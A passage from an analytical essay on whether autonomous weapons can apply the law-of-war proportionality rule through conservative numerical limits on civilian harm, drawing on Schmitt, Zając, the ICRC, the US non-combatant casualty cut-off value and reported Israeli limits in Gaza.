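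Survey participants also bear no responsibility for their answers. Nobody dies because of them, and no participant has to explain a number to a superior, a court or a bereaved family. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues think it plausible that their hypothetical cases understated the influence of facts and overstated that of ideology. Real responsibility might make officers more careful, but a commander whose own soldiers are under fire might accept more civilian deaths than he would at a desk. The surveys can't show which effect is stronger.

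Better agreement among officers in one headquarters might not solve the problem either. Officers who use the same handbook and answer to the same general may agree because the handbook gives them a number. Their agreement would then be evidence of good training, and a developer would still have to justify the number as they would any other value of *k*.

Annotators who judge recorded runs have an extra difficulty, because the recording may show who died, which they are legally required to disregard. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, designed an experiment to study this problem, in which laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience reviewed military decisions after the event. A developer can easily avoid the problem by ending every recording before the munition hits the ground.

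### What human inconsistency proves

The experiments weaken an argument that opponents of autonomous weapons often make, that only a human being can apply the proportionality rule. If two officers with the same training have limits that differ by a factor of ten, what happens to the residents depends partly on who is on duty. A fixed threshold would at least give the same result for identical attacks, regardless of the officer's politics or fatigue.

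Defenders of human judgment can fairly reply that disagreement between officers does not show that any one of them judges badly. Most of the individual experts grasped the principle, officers generally allowed more harm for a more valuable target, and the law permits a range of reasonable decisions. An officer can also notice that the launcher's crew has mutinied, and can be held accountable afterwards, whether or not she reaches the same number as her colleagues.

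The same evidence makes it hard to verify any manufacturer's claim that its munition judges proportionality as well as an experienced officer. Clear cases can expose a bad munition, but in disputed cases a tester can show at most that the munition agrees with officers about as often as they agree with each other. If the officers' kappa is 0.24, a munition could reach that level while copying their political leanings and their suspicion of unidentified bystanders.

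Consistency also makes the choice of threshold more consequential, because the developer's choice applies to every attack. Imagine a hundred launchers, each in a place where an attack would cause three expected deaths. If each of the ten invented officers decided on ten of them, they would approve forty attacks, with 120 expected deaths. A munition with a limit of four would attack all hundred, with 300 expected deaths, while one with a limit of two would attack none and leave all hundred launchers free to fire. Both limits lie inside the disputed range, so the officers' answers give the developer no reason to prefer either.

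## Setting a conservative threshold in place of the standard

If an armed force can choose a limit safely below the disputed ones, it doesn't have to determine which of them is right. The ten invented officers gave limits from 0.2 to 30 expected deaths for destroying the launcher. Defenders of proxy thresholds would set the munition's limit near the bottom of that range, accept that it won't carry out some lawful attacks, and leave those attacks to people.

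Such a limit would give testers the scoring function they lack. If the limit is one expected death, a simulated attack's score is 1 minus the expected deaths. The attack beside the apartment block scores 0.1, or −0.05 once the modeller counts the hospital patients, so a search program can rank scenarios by how close they come to failure. Passing the test would also be evidence of lawful behaviour if the limit really is safe, but most of the difficulty lies in making sure that it is.

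### A maximum for a tank

Schmitt proposed a limit of this kind in 2013, using a tank as his example. Before the mission, a person decides how much incidental harm would generally be proportionate for destroying a tank, and that figure, X, becomes the weapon's maximum. Because the value of a tank varies so much with the situation, he wants X to be "very conservative". Operators must be able to change it for another phase of the war or another area. He also thinks algorithms could refine the limit during the mission. It could rise when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks, and could depend on whether a tank is heading towards the front or away from it.

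He concedes that choosing X would be very subjective, but argues that commanders' judgments are subjective too and that the law requires them only to be reasonable.

Later that year, he returned to the idea with Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army officer who taught at the same college. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) suggest that a limit of one civilian death for destroying an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If at some point destroying a tank did not justify even one death, the commander would not use a weapon whose limit nobody can adjust. For the immediate future, they expect people to keep making the actual proportionality decision by choosing where to launch the weapon, how to program it and whether to reprogram it while it searches for targets.

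In his solo article, Schmitt asked for a limit that is both conservative and adjustable, while the joint article accepts either. A cautious designer would require both. An adjustable limit that isn't low is safe only while somebody keeps it up to date, and a low limit that nobody can adjust still depends on the commander to notice when one death has become too many.

### Dividing the judgment between people and software

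In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, argues that a number can stand in for a judgment the weapon can't make, because the judgment has three parts that different people can perform at different times. The parts are estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Software can estimate the harm, which he regards as a matter of physics. He doesn't think any software short of human-level intelligence can do the other two, but people can often do them hours or days before the strike.

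Armed forces already divide the work this way. Senior commanders decide how much harm a particular target justifies, and a pilot who knows much less about the target's importance carries out the strike. Zając would let an autonomous weapon system take the pilot's place. He adds that a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may lower the estimate of harm to fit the limit, and that software has no such motive.

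He proposes three ways to use the weapons:

- Commanders can keep them to places without civilians. He counts most naval targets and almost all air targets here, along with parts of deserts, jungles and polar regions, and fortified zones.
- Commanders can send them against a particular target, with a limit on harm that they have set for that target. The limit expires when the target's value may have changed. A railway link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.
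- Commanders can put a "price tag" on a class of hardware, such as tanks or artillery, in one sector of the front. They would decide every few days how many civilian deaths destroying one could justify.

The price tag applies to the launcher, which the munition finds by itself. Zając borrows the lawyer William Boothby's idea that destroying a working piece of military hardware has a generic value because the enemy then has one fewer. A particular tank may be worth more, such as when it blocks the road for an offensive, but the weapon has no information about this, so the price tag counts any extra value as zero. It will therefore tend to undervalue targets and rule out attacks that a better-informed person might approve. Platoon and tank commanders often know little more than this themselves, and fire because the tank threatens them or because the enemy will be weaker without it.

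Other scholars reject price tags. Markus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance how much destroying a radar at a particular moment will be worth. Zając agrees if "in advance" means before the war, but not if it means an hour before the attack. Artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, so commanders already have to judge an attack before the weapon hits. Daniele Amoroso fears that price tags would trivialise proportionality, and cites Louise Doswald-Beck's remark that nobody can say a factory is worth *x* civilians. Zając replies that nobody can defend a figure of exactly 241, but that reasonable people agree that a hundred civilian deaths would nearly always be too many for one tank, and that one usually would not.

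That reply is good, because a conservative threshold needs only a number on the safe side of the dispute. His comparison with medicine is less convincing. He points out that doctors and ethicists write formulas in advance to decide which patients to treat first or who gets a vaccine, and that few people would prefer a local physician's intuition. But those formulas compare patients with each other, while a price tag has to compare harm to residents with the value of destroying a tank.

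The word "usually" in his reply to Doswald-Beck also leaves a gap. A limit that is usually acceptable will sometimes permit an unlawful attack.

### An exact definition

A threshold is conservative if the proportionality rule permits every attack that the threshold permits. It may exclude any number of other attacks that the rule permits, so an attack that fails the threshold may still be proportionate.

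Let *h*(*c*) be the greatest harm that the rule permits in circumstances *c*. The earlier formulas were attempts to calculate *h*(*c*) for every attack. A developer setting a conservative threshold *t* has an easier task, because *t* need only be at or below *h*(*c*) in all circumstances in which the weapon might attack.

The officers' answers show how much easier this is. If the reasonable commander standard is read as leaving a margin, an attack is lawful when at least one reasonable commander could accept it. Eight of the ten officers would accept one expected death, so a limit of one is safe for the launcher if any of those eight is reasonable. A limit of six is safe only if one of the two most permissive officers is reasonable. Lowering the limit makes the result depend less on who counts as reasonable, which could not be determined from the survey. All ten officers would accept 0.2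 expected deaths. That limit might even satisfy the legal scholar Adil Haque, who, Zając reports, thinks soldiers should refrain from any attack that isn't *clearly* proportionate.

The definition covers every attack the weapon might make, including those nobody intends. The ICRC likewise holds in its 2026 position paper that commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, and that they must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike.

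### Why one number cannot cover every target

No single limit above zero is conservative for all targets. The starting point is Schmitt's observation that a strike which brings no military advantage but harms civilians breaks the rule. If no harm is acceptable for no advantage, it is reasonable to assume that the harm the rule permits also shrinks towards zero as the advantage does. The rest follows in four steps:

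1. Take any limit above zero, such as one expected death.
2. Find a lawful target that offers so little advantage that one expected death would be excessive. A launcher with a broken axle and no rockets, which the enemy is about to scrap, would do.
3. Imagine it in a place where an attack would cause exactly one expected death.
4. The threshold permits this attack and the proportionality rule forbids it, so the threshold isn't conservative.

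Lowering the limit to 0.1 doesn't help, because a target could be worth even less. A limit of one in a million might avoid this problem, since a risk of death that small is arguably too slight to matter for any lawful target. Zając likewise ignores trifles such as a felled tree in a dense forest. But a limit that low would stop nearly every attack near people.

A limit above zero therefore needs conditions that guarantee a minimum advantage. If the conditions ensure that the advantage is at least *a*, and the rule permits *t* expected deaths for an advantage of *a*, then *t* is conservative while the conditions hold. For the launcher, a commander might allow one expected death on these terms:

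- the target is a rocket launcher of a named type;
- it is in the northern sector;
- the enemy is still firing rockets from that sector, and no ceasefire is in force;
- fewer than six hours have passed since the commander last confirmed the limit.

If any of these terms fails, the limit drops to zero. The last term matters when the enemy jams communications. A munition will stop attacking if its permission expires unless headquarters renews it, but it will keep attacking on an outdated judgment if its permission lasts until headquarters cancels it. Zając compares a weapon that nobody can inform of a surrender to a soldier who is out of contact, and sees no wrongdoing in either case. He may be right about blame, but a short expiry time would prevent some of those attacks.

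The terms cannot guarantee that every launcher works. Zając admits that a weapon will probably fail to recognise abandoned equipment, and says the commander has to take this into account. The commander can do so by reducing the number of expected deaths she would accept in proportion to the chance that a launcher is abandoned. Suppose she would accept two expected deaths for a working launcher and none for an abandoned one. If 30 per cent of the launchers in the sector are abandoned, she would accept 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and a limit of one is still safe. If 60 per cent are abandoned, she would accept only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and a limit of one is too high.

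The mutinous crew is a harder case because the terms do not require the crew to be loyal. If nobody on the attacker's side could reasonably have known of the mutiny, the attack may still be lawful, since the attacker did anticipate a real advantage. If headquarters knew, the attack is unlawful even though it meets every term. Headquarters therefore needs a way to withdraw the limit for reasons its writers did not foresee.

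### A cap on rare large losses

A ceiling of one expected death permits the munition to attack the launcher beside the apartment block, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9. But that average includes a one-in-twenty chance of killing twelve people, which the officers who called one expected death acceptable may not have had in mind. A specifier can add a second limit, requiring that the chance of ten or more deaths not exceed 1 per cent.

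| Site | Expected deaths | Chance of ten or more deaths | Ceiling of one expected death | Cap of 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 0.9 | 5% | Pass | Fail | Refuse |
| Pump house | 0.9 | 0% | Pass | Pass | Permit |

The cap distinguishes between two sites with the same average. It must be used with the ceiling, because an attack certain to kill nine people would satisfy the cap.

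Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues recommend a similar way of assessing risk in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and place each risk in a matrix by the likelihood and severity of the harm, so a rare disaster and a frequent small loss occupy different cells even if the average harm is equal. They also consider the quality of the evidence behind the probabilities. They want governments and other affected parties to settle tolerance levels through deliberation, and their framework doesn't provide the figures of ten deaths and 1 per cent.

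A single cap also leaves a gap just below it. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of killing nine people has an average of 0.9 and no chance of killing ten, so it passes both tests. One remedy is a sliding cap that becomes stricter as the number of deaths, *n*, rises:

chance of *n* or more deaths ≤ 1 ÷ *n*²

This rule allows a 25 per cent chance of two or more deaths, about 1.2 per cent for nine or more, and 1 per cent for ten or more. It rules out both the attack that might kill nine people and the one beside the apartment block, but still permits the one beside the pump house. The Netherlands has used a guideline of this form, with far smaller probabilities, for accidents at chemical plants. Squaring *n* gives large losses extra weight, and the specifier has to defend that choice too.

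### Many strikes under one limit

A limit that looks cautious for one attack can permit a lot of harm when a force applies it repeatedly. A specification that contains only the ceiling permits twenty attacks like the one beside the apartment block, with 20 × 0.9 = 18 expected deaths in total. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack kills twelve people is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The chance that nobody dies in any of the twenty is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, even though no deaths is the most likely result of each single attack.

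The cap would rule out all twenty attacks. Even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of causing ten or more deaths, the most the cap allows, the chance that at least one of the twenty would do so would be about 18 per cent.

The attacks may still be proportionate despite these totals, because destroying twenty launchers also brings more advantage than destroying one. But a commander who approves the ceiling is approving the totals too, so she has to judge whether twenty launchers justify eighteen expected deaths. She could approve a ceiling of one death per launcher without considering that question. The answer may be yes if the attacks will end the rocket fire, and no if the enemy can replace each launcher within a day.

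The assumption of independence can also lead to an underestimate of the risk. All twenty munitions use the same model, so if it underestimates how many people are at home in the evening, it does so at every site. If the true chance of twelve deaths at each site is 10 per cent instead of 5, the chance of this happening at least once rises from 64 to 88 per cent.

A specification can limit the total by capping expected deaths across the whole operation, for example at five in the northern sector. Five attacks with 0.9 expected deaths each would total 4.5, so the cap would rule out a sixth. This works only if the munitions can share a running total. If jamming is likely, headquarters would have to divide the cap beforehand, and an equal division among twenty munitions would allow each 0.25 expected deaths, so none could attack beside the apartment block. Launching fewer munitions is a simpler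 way to limit the total.

### Using the weapon only where civilians are absent

A limit of zero incidental harm is the only one that is conservative for every target. An attack that causes no incidental harm cannot cause excessive incidental harm, however little the target is worth, so nobody needs to assess the military advantage to apply the proportionality rule.

The ICRC favours something close to this. In 2021, its *Autonomous weapons* recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest. The restrictions could confine those weapons to targets that are military by nature and to situations without civilians or civilian objects. They would also limit the duration, area and scale of use, and require supervision by a human who can intervene. The limit on scale would help address the harm that accumulates over many strikes.

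Armed forces already do much of this. According to the ICRC's position paper of October 2025, they generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by measures such as barriers, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC worries that loitering munitions and other offensive weapons are widening the range of targets and places of use.

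The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who took part in the same 2015 Völkerrechtsblog debate as Rieke Arendt, defends a less restrictive approach. Sebastian Wuschka had argued that using autonomous weapons is always unlawful because they cannot assess proportionality. Crootof replied that a commander may authorise a weapon after determining that every action it could take, within a defined area and a limited time, would be proportionate. Her example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and destroys them. The person who launches it doesn't know which radar it will hit, but does know that it will attack only radars that meet its programmed parameters, within a limited area and time.

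Crootof's condition applies the definition of a conservative threshold to a whole mission. It can be met even when civilians are present. A Harpy could attack a radar near a technician's house, provided the commander had already considered that radar or the worst radar site in the area. The condition would not normally allow a long unsupervised mission or one in unknown territory, because the weapon might meet something the commander had not considered.

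A ban on use near civilians is easier to test than a limit of one expected death, but it still needs a numerical threshold above zero. Even in a desert, an unseen shepherd may be nearby, so the expected harm is never exactly zero. The specification therefore has to define absence, for example as a chance of less than one in a thousand that anyone is within 300 metres. People can dispute that figure too, but they would be arguing about a remote risk to a shepherd rather than about what military advantage would justify killing a family in an apartment block.

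### The cost of refusing lawful attacks

The obvious objection to a conservative threshold is that it would rule out some lawful attacks. Amoroso thinks a weapon that had to avoid all harm to civilians would be a "pointlessly expensive piece of weaponry". Zając replies that even under this restriction, autonomous weapons could still attack most naval and almost all air targets, which matter most to today's military planners. He adds that a loss of military usefulness is not in itself an ethical problem.

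A threshold that is conservative about breaking the law doesn't always minimise civilian deaths, because refusing an attack can also harm civilians. On the figures used earlier, the launcher's rockets would kill an average of 1.2 people in the town. A munition that refuses to attack the launcher because the attack would cause 1.05 expected deaths leaves the town exposed to those rockets.

A limit that applies only to autonomous weapons can also lead a commander to use a more destructive weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes an enemy command centre in a city that usually has five to ten civilians inside, and assumes that its value justifies up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and slightly endanger workers in the office next door. A small autonomous drone with a firearm would kill the soldiers and an expected three to five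 civilians, because it sometimes mistakes objects such as mops for rifles. The article concludes that the law requires the drone because it is the less harmful of two feasible means. A proxy threshold of two deaths for autonomous weapons would forbid the drone, and a commander who then lawfully dropped the bomb would kill more people.

Some critics would say that the drone breaks a different rule, the ban on attacking civilians, because it would aim at the cleaner with the mop. The article argues that the commander directs the attack at the command centre, and that a drone is not an agent that can attack anyone in the legal sense. Whether or not that is right, a specifier's harm figure would have to include people the weapon mistakes for soldiers.

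The best reply to the objection about cost is that a munition that refuses an attack can send its estimate to a person, who applies the proportionality rule itself and may approve the attack. If that person is considering another weapon, they should compare the two weapons, as the duty to take precautions already requires. This reply is weakest when communications are lost or the fighting moves quickly, since either can prevent a person from answering in time. Zając names these two conditions as the chief reasons to use autonomous weapons.

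### Enemies who learn the threshold

An enemy who knows that the munition will not attack if the expected civilian deaths exceed one can park every launcher beside a building where the estimate is 1.1. The enemy could also exploit the proportionality rule itself by illegally hiding among civilians, but without a fixed threshold, nobody can calculate exactly how many residents would make an attack disproportionate.

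Keeping the limit secret helps only for a time, since the enemy can infer it from which launchers survive. Headquarters could raise the limit in response, but residents would then bear more risk because of the enemy's conduct. Varying the limit at random between 0.5 and 1 would make it harder to infer. Every value in that range is conservative if 1 is, so the only drawback would be forgoing some lawful attacks. Referring the refused targets to an officer is probably a better response, because an enemy who has learned the munition's limit still doesn't know what the officer will decide.

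The enemy can also use decoys to undermine the guarantee of a minimum advantage. The munition may classify a wooden decoy beside an apartment block as a launcher, and destroying the decoy gains almost nothing. The ICRC lists deception and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Decoys affect the limit in the same way as abandoned launchers. If 60 per cent of the apparent launchers in the sector are decoys, a commander who would accept two expected deaths for a real launcher should accept only 0.8 for an apparent one, and she should lower the limit when she learns that the enemy has started building decoys.

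### Errors in the estimate

The munition compares the limit with its own estimate, so even a safe limit can permit too much harm if the estimate is too low. A reasonable mistake doesn't make an attack unlawful, but once testers know that a model makes errors of a certain size, a commander can't reasonably ignore them. If the true figure can be up to twice the estimate, the munition must be set to block any attack with an estimate above 0.5 to be sure of staying within a limit of one. The average estimate for the attack beside the apartment block would then be enough to rule it out.

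A model that is right on average can still permit attacks that exceed the limit. Imagine 100 sites where an attack would cause 1.2 expected deaths. The model's estimate is 0.3 too low at fifty of them and 0.3 too high at the others, so its average estimate is 1.2 and it appears unbiased. But with a limit of one expected death, the munition attacks only the fifty sites where the estimate is 0.9, and every one of those attacks exceeds the limit. Testers should therefore measure the error among the attacks that the threshold permits, because the threshold selects the sites where the model has underestimated the harm.

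The cap on large losses is harder to check than the ceiling. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of ten or more deaths is below 1 per cent, a tester would need about 300 comparable attacks with no such outcome, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. No force will have that record, so the tester must rely on a simulator or confine the weapon to places where hardly anyone could be hurt. This difficulty is a practical argument for the ICRC's approach.

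### Letting the weapon adjust its own limit

Schmitt suggests that the weapon could refine its limit during the mission. This would permit some of the lawful attacks that a fixed limit rules out, but it would also return part of the judgment of military advantage to the machine, and Schmitt doubts that machines will soon be able to make that judgment robustly.

A defender could point out that people still make the judgment if they write the adjustments beforehand, but each adjustment is then a separate threshold. The program might contain a table that allows one expected death for a lone tank and two for each tank in a group of five or more. The weapon would only count tanks, and the result would resemble the table in Arkin's ethical governor. The limit of two is conservative only if a group of five tanks always offers enough advantage to justify two expected deaths per tank.

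Lowering a limit is therefore safer than raising it. If a limit is conservative, any lower limit is too, because it permits only attacks that the original would also permit. The weapon can safely lower its limit when a tank is heading away from the front. If the tank is only going to refuel, the weapon may refuse an attack that the rule permits. But if the weapon raises its limit by mistake, it can let through an attack that the rule forbids.

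Five tanks standing close together might be about to attack, or they might be in a repair yard beside workers' housing, without engines and worth less than one moving tank. A limit based on the number of tanks would rise in the second case, when it ought to fall. Requiring the engines to be warm would only lead to more exceptions. It is safer to let the weapon lower its own limit and to require headquarters, which may know about the repair yard, to approve any increase.

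## Numerical thresholds in military operations and in court

Armed forces have used numerical limits on civilian harm for more than twenty years, so their experience can help test the case for a conservative threshold. The best documented limit is the American non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a higher command. A strike below the NCV could still be unlawful.

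### How the NCV worked

The procedure appears in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction to the American armed forces. Staff first look for ways to avoid harm, such as a different weapon, a delayed fuse or another direction of attack. If some harm still seems unavoidable, they estimate the casualties for each building or open area that the weapon would affect:

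casualties = (area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × share affected × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors. For people in a building, it is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the weapon's danger radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

Suppose the apartment block beside the launcher has 12,000 square feet of floor space, the weapon would affect half of it, and two people per 1,000 square feet are at home at night. If the building lies only in the outer half of the radius, the estimate is 12 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 3 casualties. If one corner reaches the inner half, the estimate is 12. With an NCV of five, moving the aim point by a few feet could change who must approve the strike.

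Analysts add up the figures, round the total up to a whole number and compare it with the NCV. They class the strike as "low" if the total is at or below the NCV and "high" if it is above. A "high" strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless one of them has delegated that power.

This estimate is cruder than the one in the invented engagement. It is a single number, so it can't show that an attack has a one-in-twenty chance of killing twelve people. It includes the injured, although public accounts of NCVs usually mention only deaths. It leaves out weapon malfunctions, delivery errors and unpredictable passers-by. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against ever presenting it as an expected "casualty count". They also note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, a mistake that an estimate of the harm around the right target can't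 reveal.

The last step of the method is to ask whether the harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and whether the rules of engagement require a decision from the next level of command. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing from later that year, repeats both questions. The NCV helps answer only the second. The 2009 instruction states that nothing in the method limits or increases a commander's obligations under the law of war. A later version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), directs commanders to apply the method while they evaluate proportionality.

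### When the NCV began

The Joint Chiefs defined the term NCV in their instruction of February 2009, so accounts that say the United States introduced NCVs in 2011 date them too late. The use of numerical limits is older still. According to Human Rights Watch, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve every strike in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that was expected to cause more than thirty civilian casualties. Crawford (2016) also gives a value of thirty for Iraq after the invasion, citing American documents that WikiLeaks released.

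Accounts of the 2003 limit differ on whether a strike expected to cause exactly thirty deaths needed higher approval, a detail that a programmer would have to settle. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, who recalled that up to 29 deaths in a strike against Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", but that thirty required approval from Rumsfeld or the President. Human Rights Watch puts the boundary above thirty, as the 2009 procedure would.

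Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traces the idea to 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily that an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar with four other people that night. Gersten believed they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer said they might be civilians and stopped the strike. Some months later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on numerical limits in advance. Gersten said that with a limit of six, a general who saw four possible civilians could have gone ahead and told the lawyers to stand down.

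This is one officer's recollection, and he is critical of NCVs. But if it is accurate, some of the limit's designers wanted it to help commanders attack as well as to make them stop and ask for approval.

### Reported values

The values varied with the target and the campaign. Most of those below come from Defense Daily:

| Target or campaign | Reported NCV |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 |
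| A low-level enemy commander | Typically 0 |
| Most targets during much of the Obama administration, until late 2016 | 0 |

In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former official described several tiers of approval, with each higher casualty estimate requiring a more senior commander. The article found no clear method for choosing the values and reported that military personnel often relied on their own subjective assessments. The NCV thus had the same weakness as *k* in the formulas, because someone had to choose its value without a way to derive it.

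None of these values was a conservative threshold, and none had to be, because the commander was supposed to judge proportionality separately.

### Whether higher approval restrained anyone

How well planners can limit civilian harm seems to depend on how much time they have. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners reviewed more than 11,000 aim points. A senior official told Human Rights Watch that the planners dropped many and changed others to reduce civilian harm. They briefed President Bush on 24 to 28 targets that still had high estimates of such harm, and American forces hit 20 of them. Human Rights Watch investigated in Iraq for a month and concluded that the process had worked well for most targets chosen in advance.

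The limit on estimated casualties worked badly for strikes on Iraqi leaders because it depended on a proper estimate, and staff planned these strikes in a hurry. A Defense Department source said that some had no adequate casualty estimate because there seemed to be no time to make one.

American aircraft carried out fifty such strikes and killed none of the intended leaders. In the four that Human Rights Watch examined, 42 civilians died. These failures also show a weakness in setting a limit by rank, which assumes that the leader is there. If each strike had a 6 per cent chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the probability of fifty failures in a row would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 per cent, so the true chance of success was probably lower than 6 per cent. A commander who would accept thirty deaths to be certain of killing a leader, and who discounts for failure as she would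 for decoys, should accept only 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 deaths for a 6 per cent chance. Commanders couldn't have known the success rate on the first day, but they could have learned from the early failures. Human Rights Watch blames poor assessment after the strikes for the decision to continue.

In the later campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), Gersten sometimes had to ask General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, for permission to exceed the NCV. He described waking Austin at night to request a value of 15, and said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Business Insider also quotes the writer Andrew Cockburn, who calls higher approval in the earlier period "pretty much pro forma".

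A perfect approval rate doesn't prove that the requirement had no effect. Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case, and officers with weaker cases may have changed or dropped their plans. Measuring the effect would require information about those strikes too, which approval records don't include because nobody made the requests.

### Why the Pentagon dropped it

A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department stopped using NCVs in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine because it had found them neither effective nor useful. Critics disagreed about whether this was a loss. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said an NCV, or something like it, forced commanders to discuss civilian casualties before entering a new theatre of war. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, thought commanders far from the fighting needed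 such a check. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the zero value used in some years went far beyond what the law required and prolonged the war, giving ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

Garlasco, by then an adviser to the Dutch peace organisation PAX, criticised the numbers behind the limit. He and his colleagues had used old census figures when they worked on targeting for the Iraq war in 2003. He said that in more than twenty years the Pentagon had not reconciled its predicted civilian deaths with the actual ones. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, also reported differences between predictions and outcomes, and thought the Pentagon could and should measure them.

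A strike in Mosul shows how much a casualty estimate can miss. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed two ISIS snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside. The investigator wrote that if the officer had known, he would have judged proportionality drastically differently and refused the strike. Even a very low limit on expected civilian deaths would have prevented the strike only if the estimate had included those people.

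### The reported Israeli limits in Gaza

Journalists have reported much higher limits for Israeli strikes in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a targeting program called Lavender. Abraham based it on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. In December 2024, the New York Times published its own investigation, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

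| Target | +972 | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking fighter | Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in the first weeks | Up to 20 civilians at risk per strike from 7 October; more than 10 needed special permission from 5 November in some cases |
| Senior commander | More than 100 civilian deaths, authorised on several occasions | More than 100 civilians at risk, approved by senior officers on a few occasions |

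Both investigations describe a sharp change from earlier practice. According to +972's sources, the army had previously not authorised any civilian deaths in strikes to kill low-ranking fighters. The Times reported that in earlier wars with Hamas, officers often had to expect no civilian harm before they could strike. They could sometimes risk five civilians, but only rarely ten or more. The Guardian published accounts from the same six officers on the same day as +972. One of them said the limit rose and fell during the war and was at one point as low as five.

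The order of 7 October, as the Times describes it, worked much like an NCV. Mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that put up to twenty civilians at risk, and anything above that needed more senior approval. On 8 October the military added a limit of 500 civilians endangered per day across all strikes in Gaza, then removed it two days later. Military officials told the Times that the daily limit was a precaution to restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, who had proposed a preset maximum a decade earlier, warned that mid-ranking officers might treat the daily limit as a quota to be reached.

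The Israeli military disputes its critics' conclusions. In response to the April reports, it denied using an AI system to identify militants, described its systems as tools for analysts, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said it assesses each target individually and does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods. It also pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack and to the militants' practice of hiding among civilians.

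The reported numbers alone can't show that a particular strike was disproportionate, because officers may have judged each strike separately, as the military says they did. But if officers treated a limit of twenty civilian deaths as enough to approve a strike on any low-ranking fighter, nobody applied the proportionality rule to those strikes. Twenty is far too high to replace the rule, because killing one such fighter at home will often bring only a small military advantage, and twenty civilian deaths would then be excessive.

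### From check to permission

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes the NCV as part of a long trend towards replacing legal and ethical judgments with numbers. She traces this trend back to the Vietnam War, when the US military used a computerised system to score the security of villages. The scores rested on subjective reports that officials could manipulate, even though they looked objective. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy", after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary of the time, for the habit of trusting whatever can be measured and ignoring the rest.

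After Vietnam, the American military worked increasingly to link sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could act faster on shared data. It also developed methods for estimating collateral damage, at first mainly to buildings and later to people. Once staff could estimate the casualties from each strike, commanders could set a limit on the estimated number. Dorsey fears that AI will extend this trend by producing more figures faster and leaving less time to question them.

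She argues that officers come to treat an NCV, a number meant to trigger scrutiny, as an amount of harm that needs no scrutiny. One of the mechanisms is anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgments towards it. Officers who know that the limit is twenty may regard an estimate of twelve deaths as moderate, although they might have found it shocking if nobody had mentioned twenty. They may also stop looking for a less harmful method once the estimate is below the limit, even though the duty to take precautions still applies.

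Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, describes the purpose of NCVs differently. On his account, commanders used the number to determine when to refer a decision to a superior, and it was never meant to define how much harm is lawful. Similarly, a bank may require a manager's signature for large loans without implying that every small loan is sound.

The 2009 instruction confirms Corn's account of what the NCV was supposed to do. But that doesn't refute Dorsey, whose claim is about how people use it. The evidence on its use is mixed and mostly anecdotal. Garlasco's recollection that 29 deaths were "not a problem" fits Dorsey's argument, as does Gersten's story of the conference. The instruction itself may have encouraged the confusion, because it classes a strike with an estimate of thirty casualties and an NCV of thirty as "low". An officer in a hurry could easily take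 that word as a judgment about the harm, when it describes only who may approve the strike.

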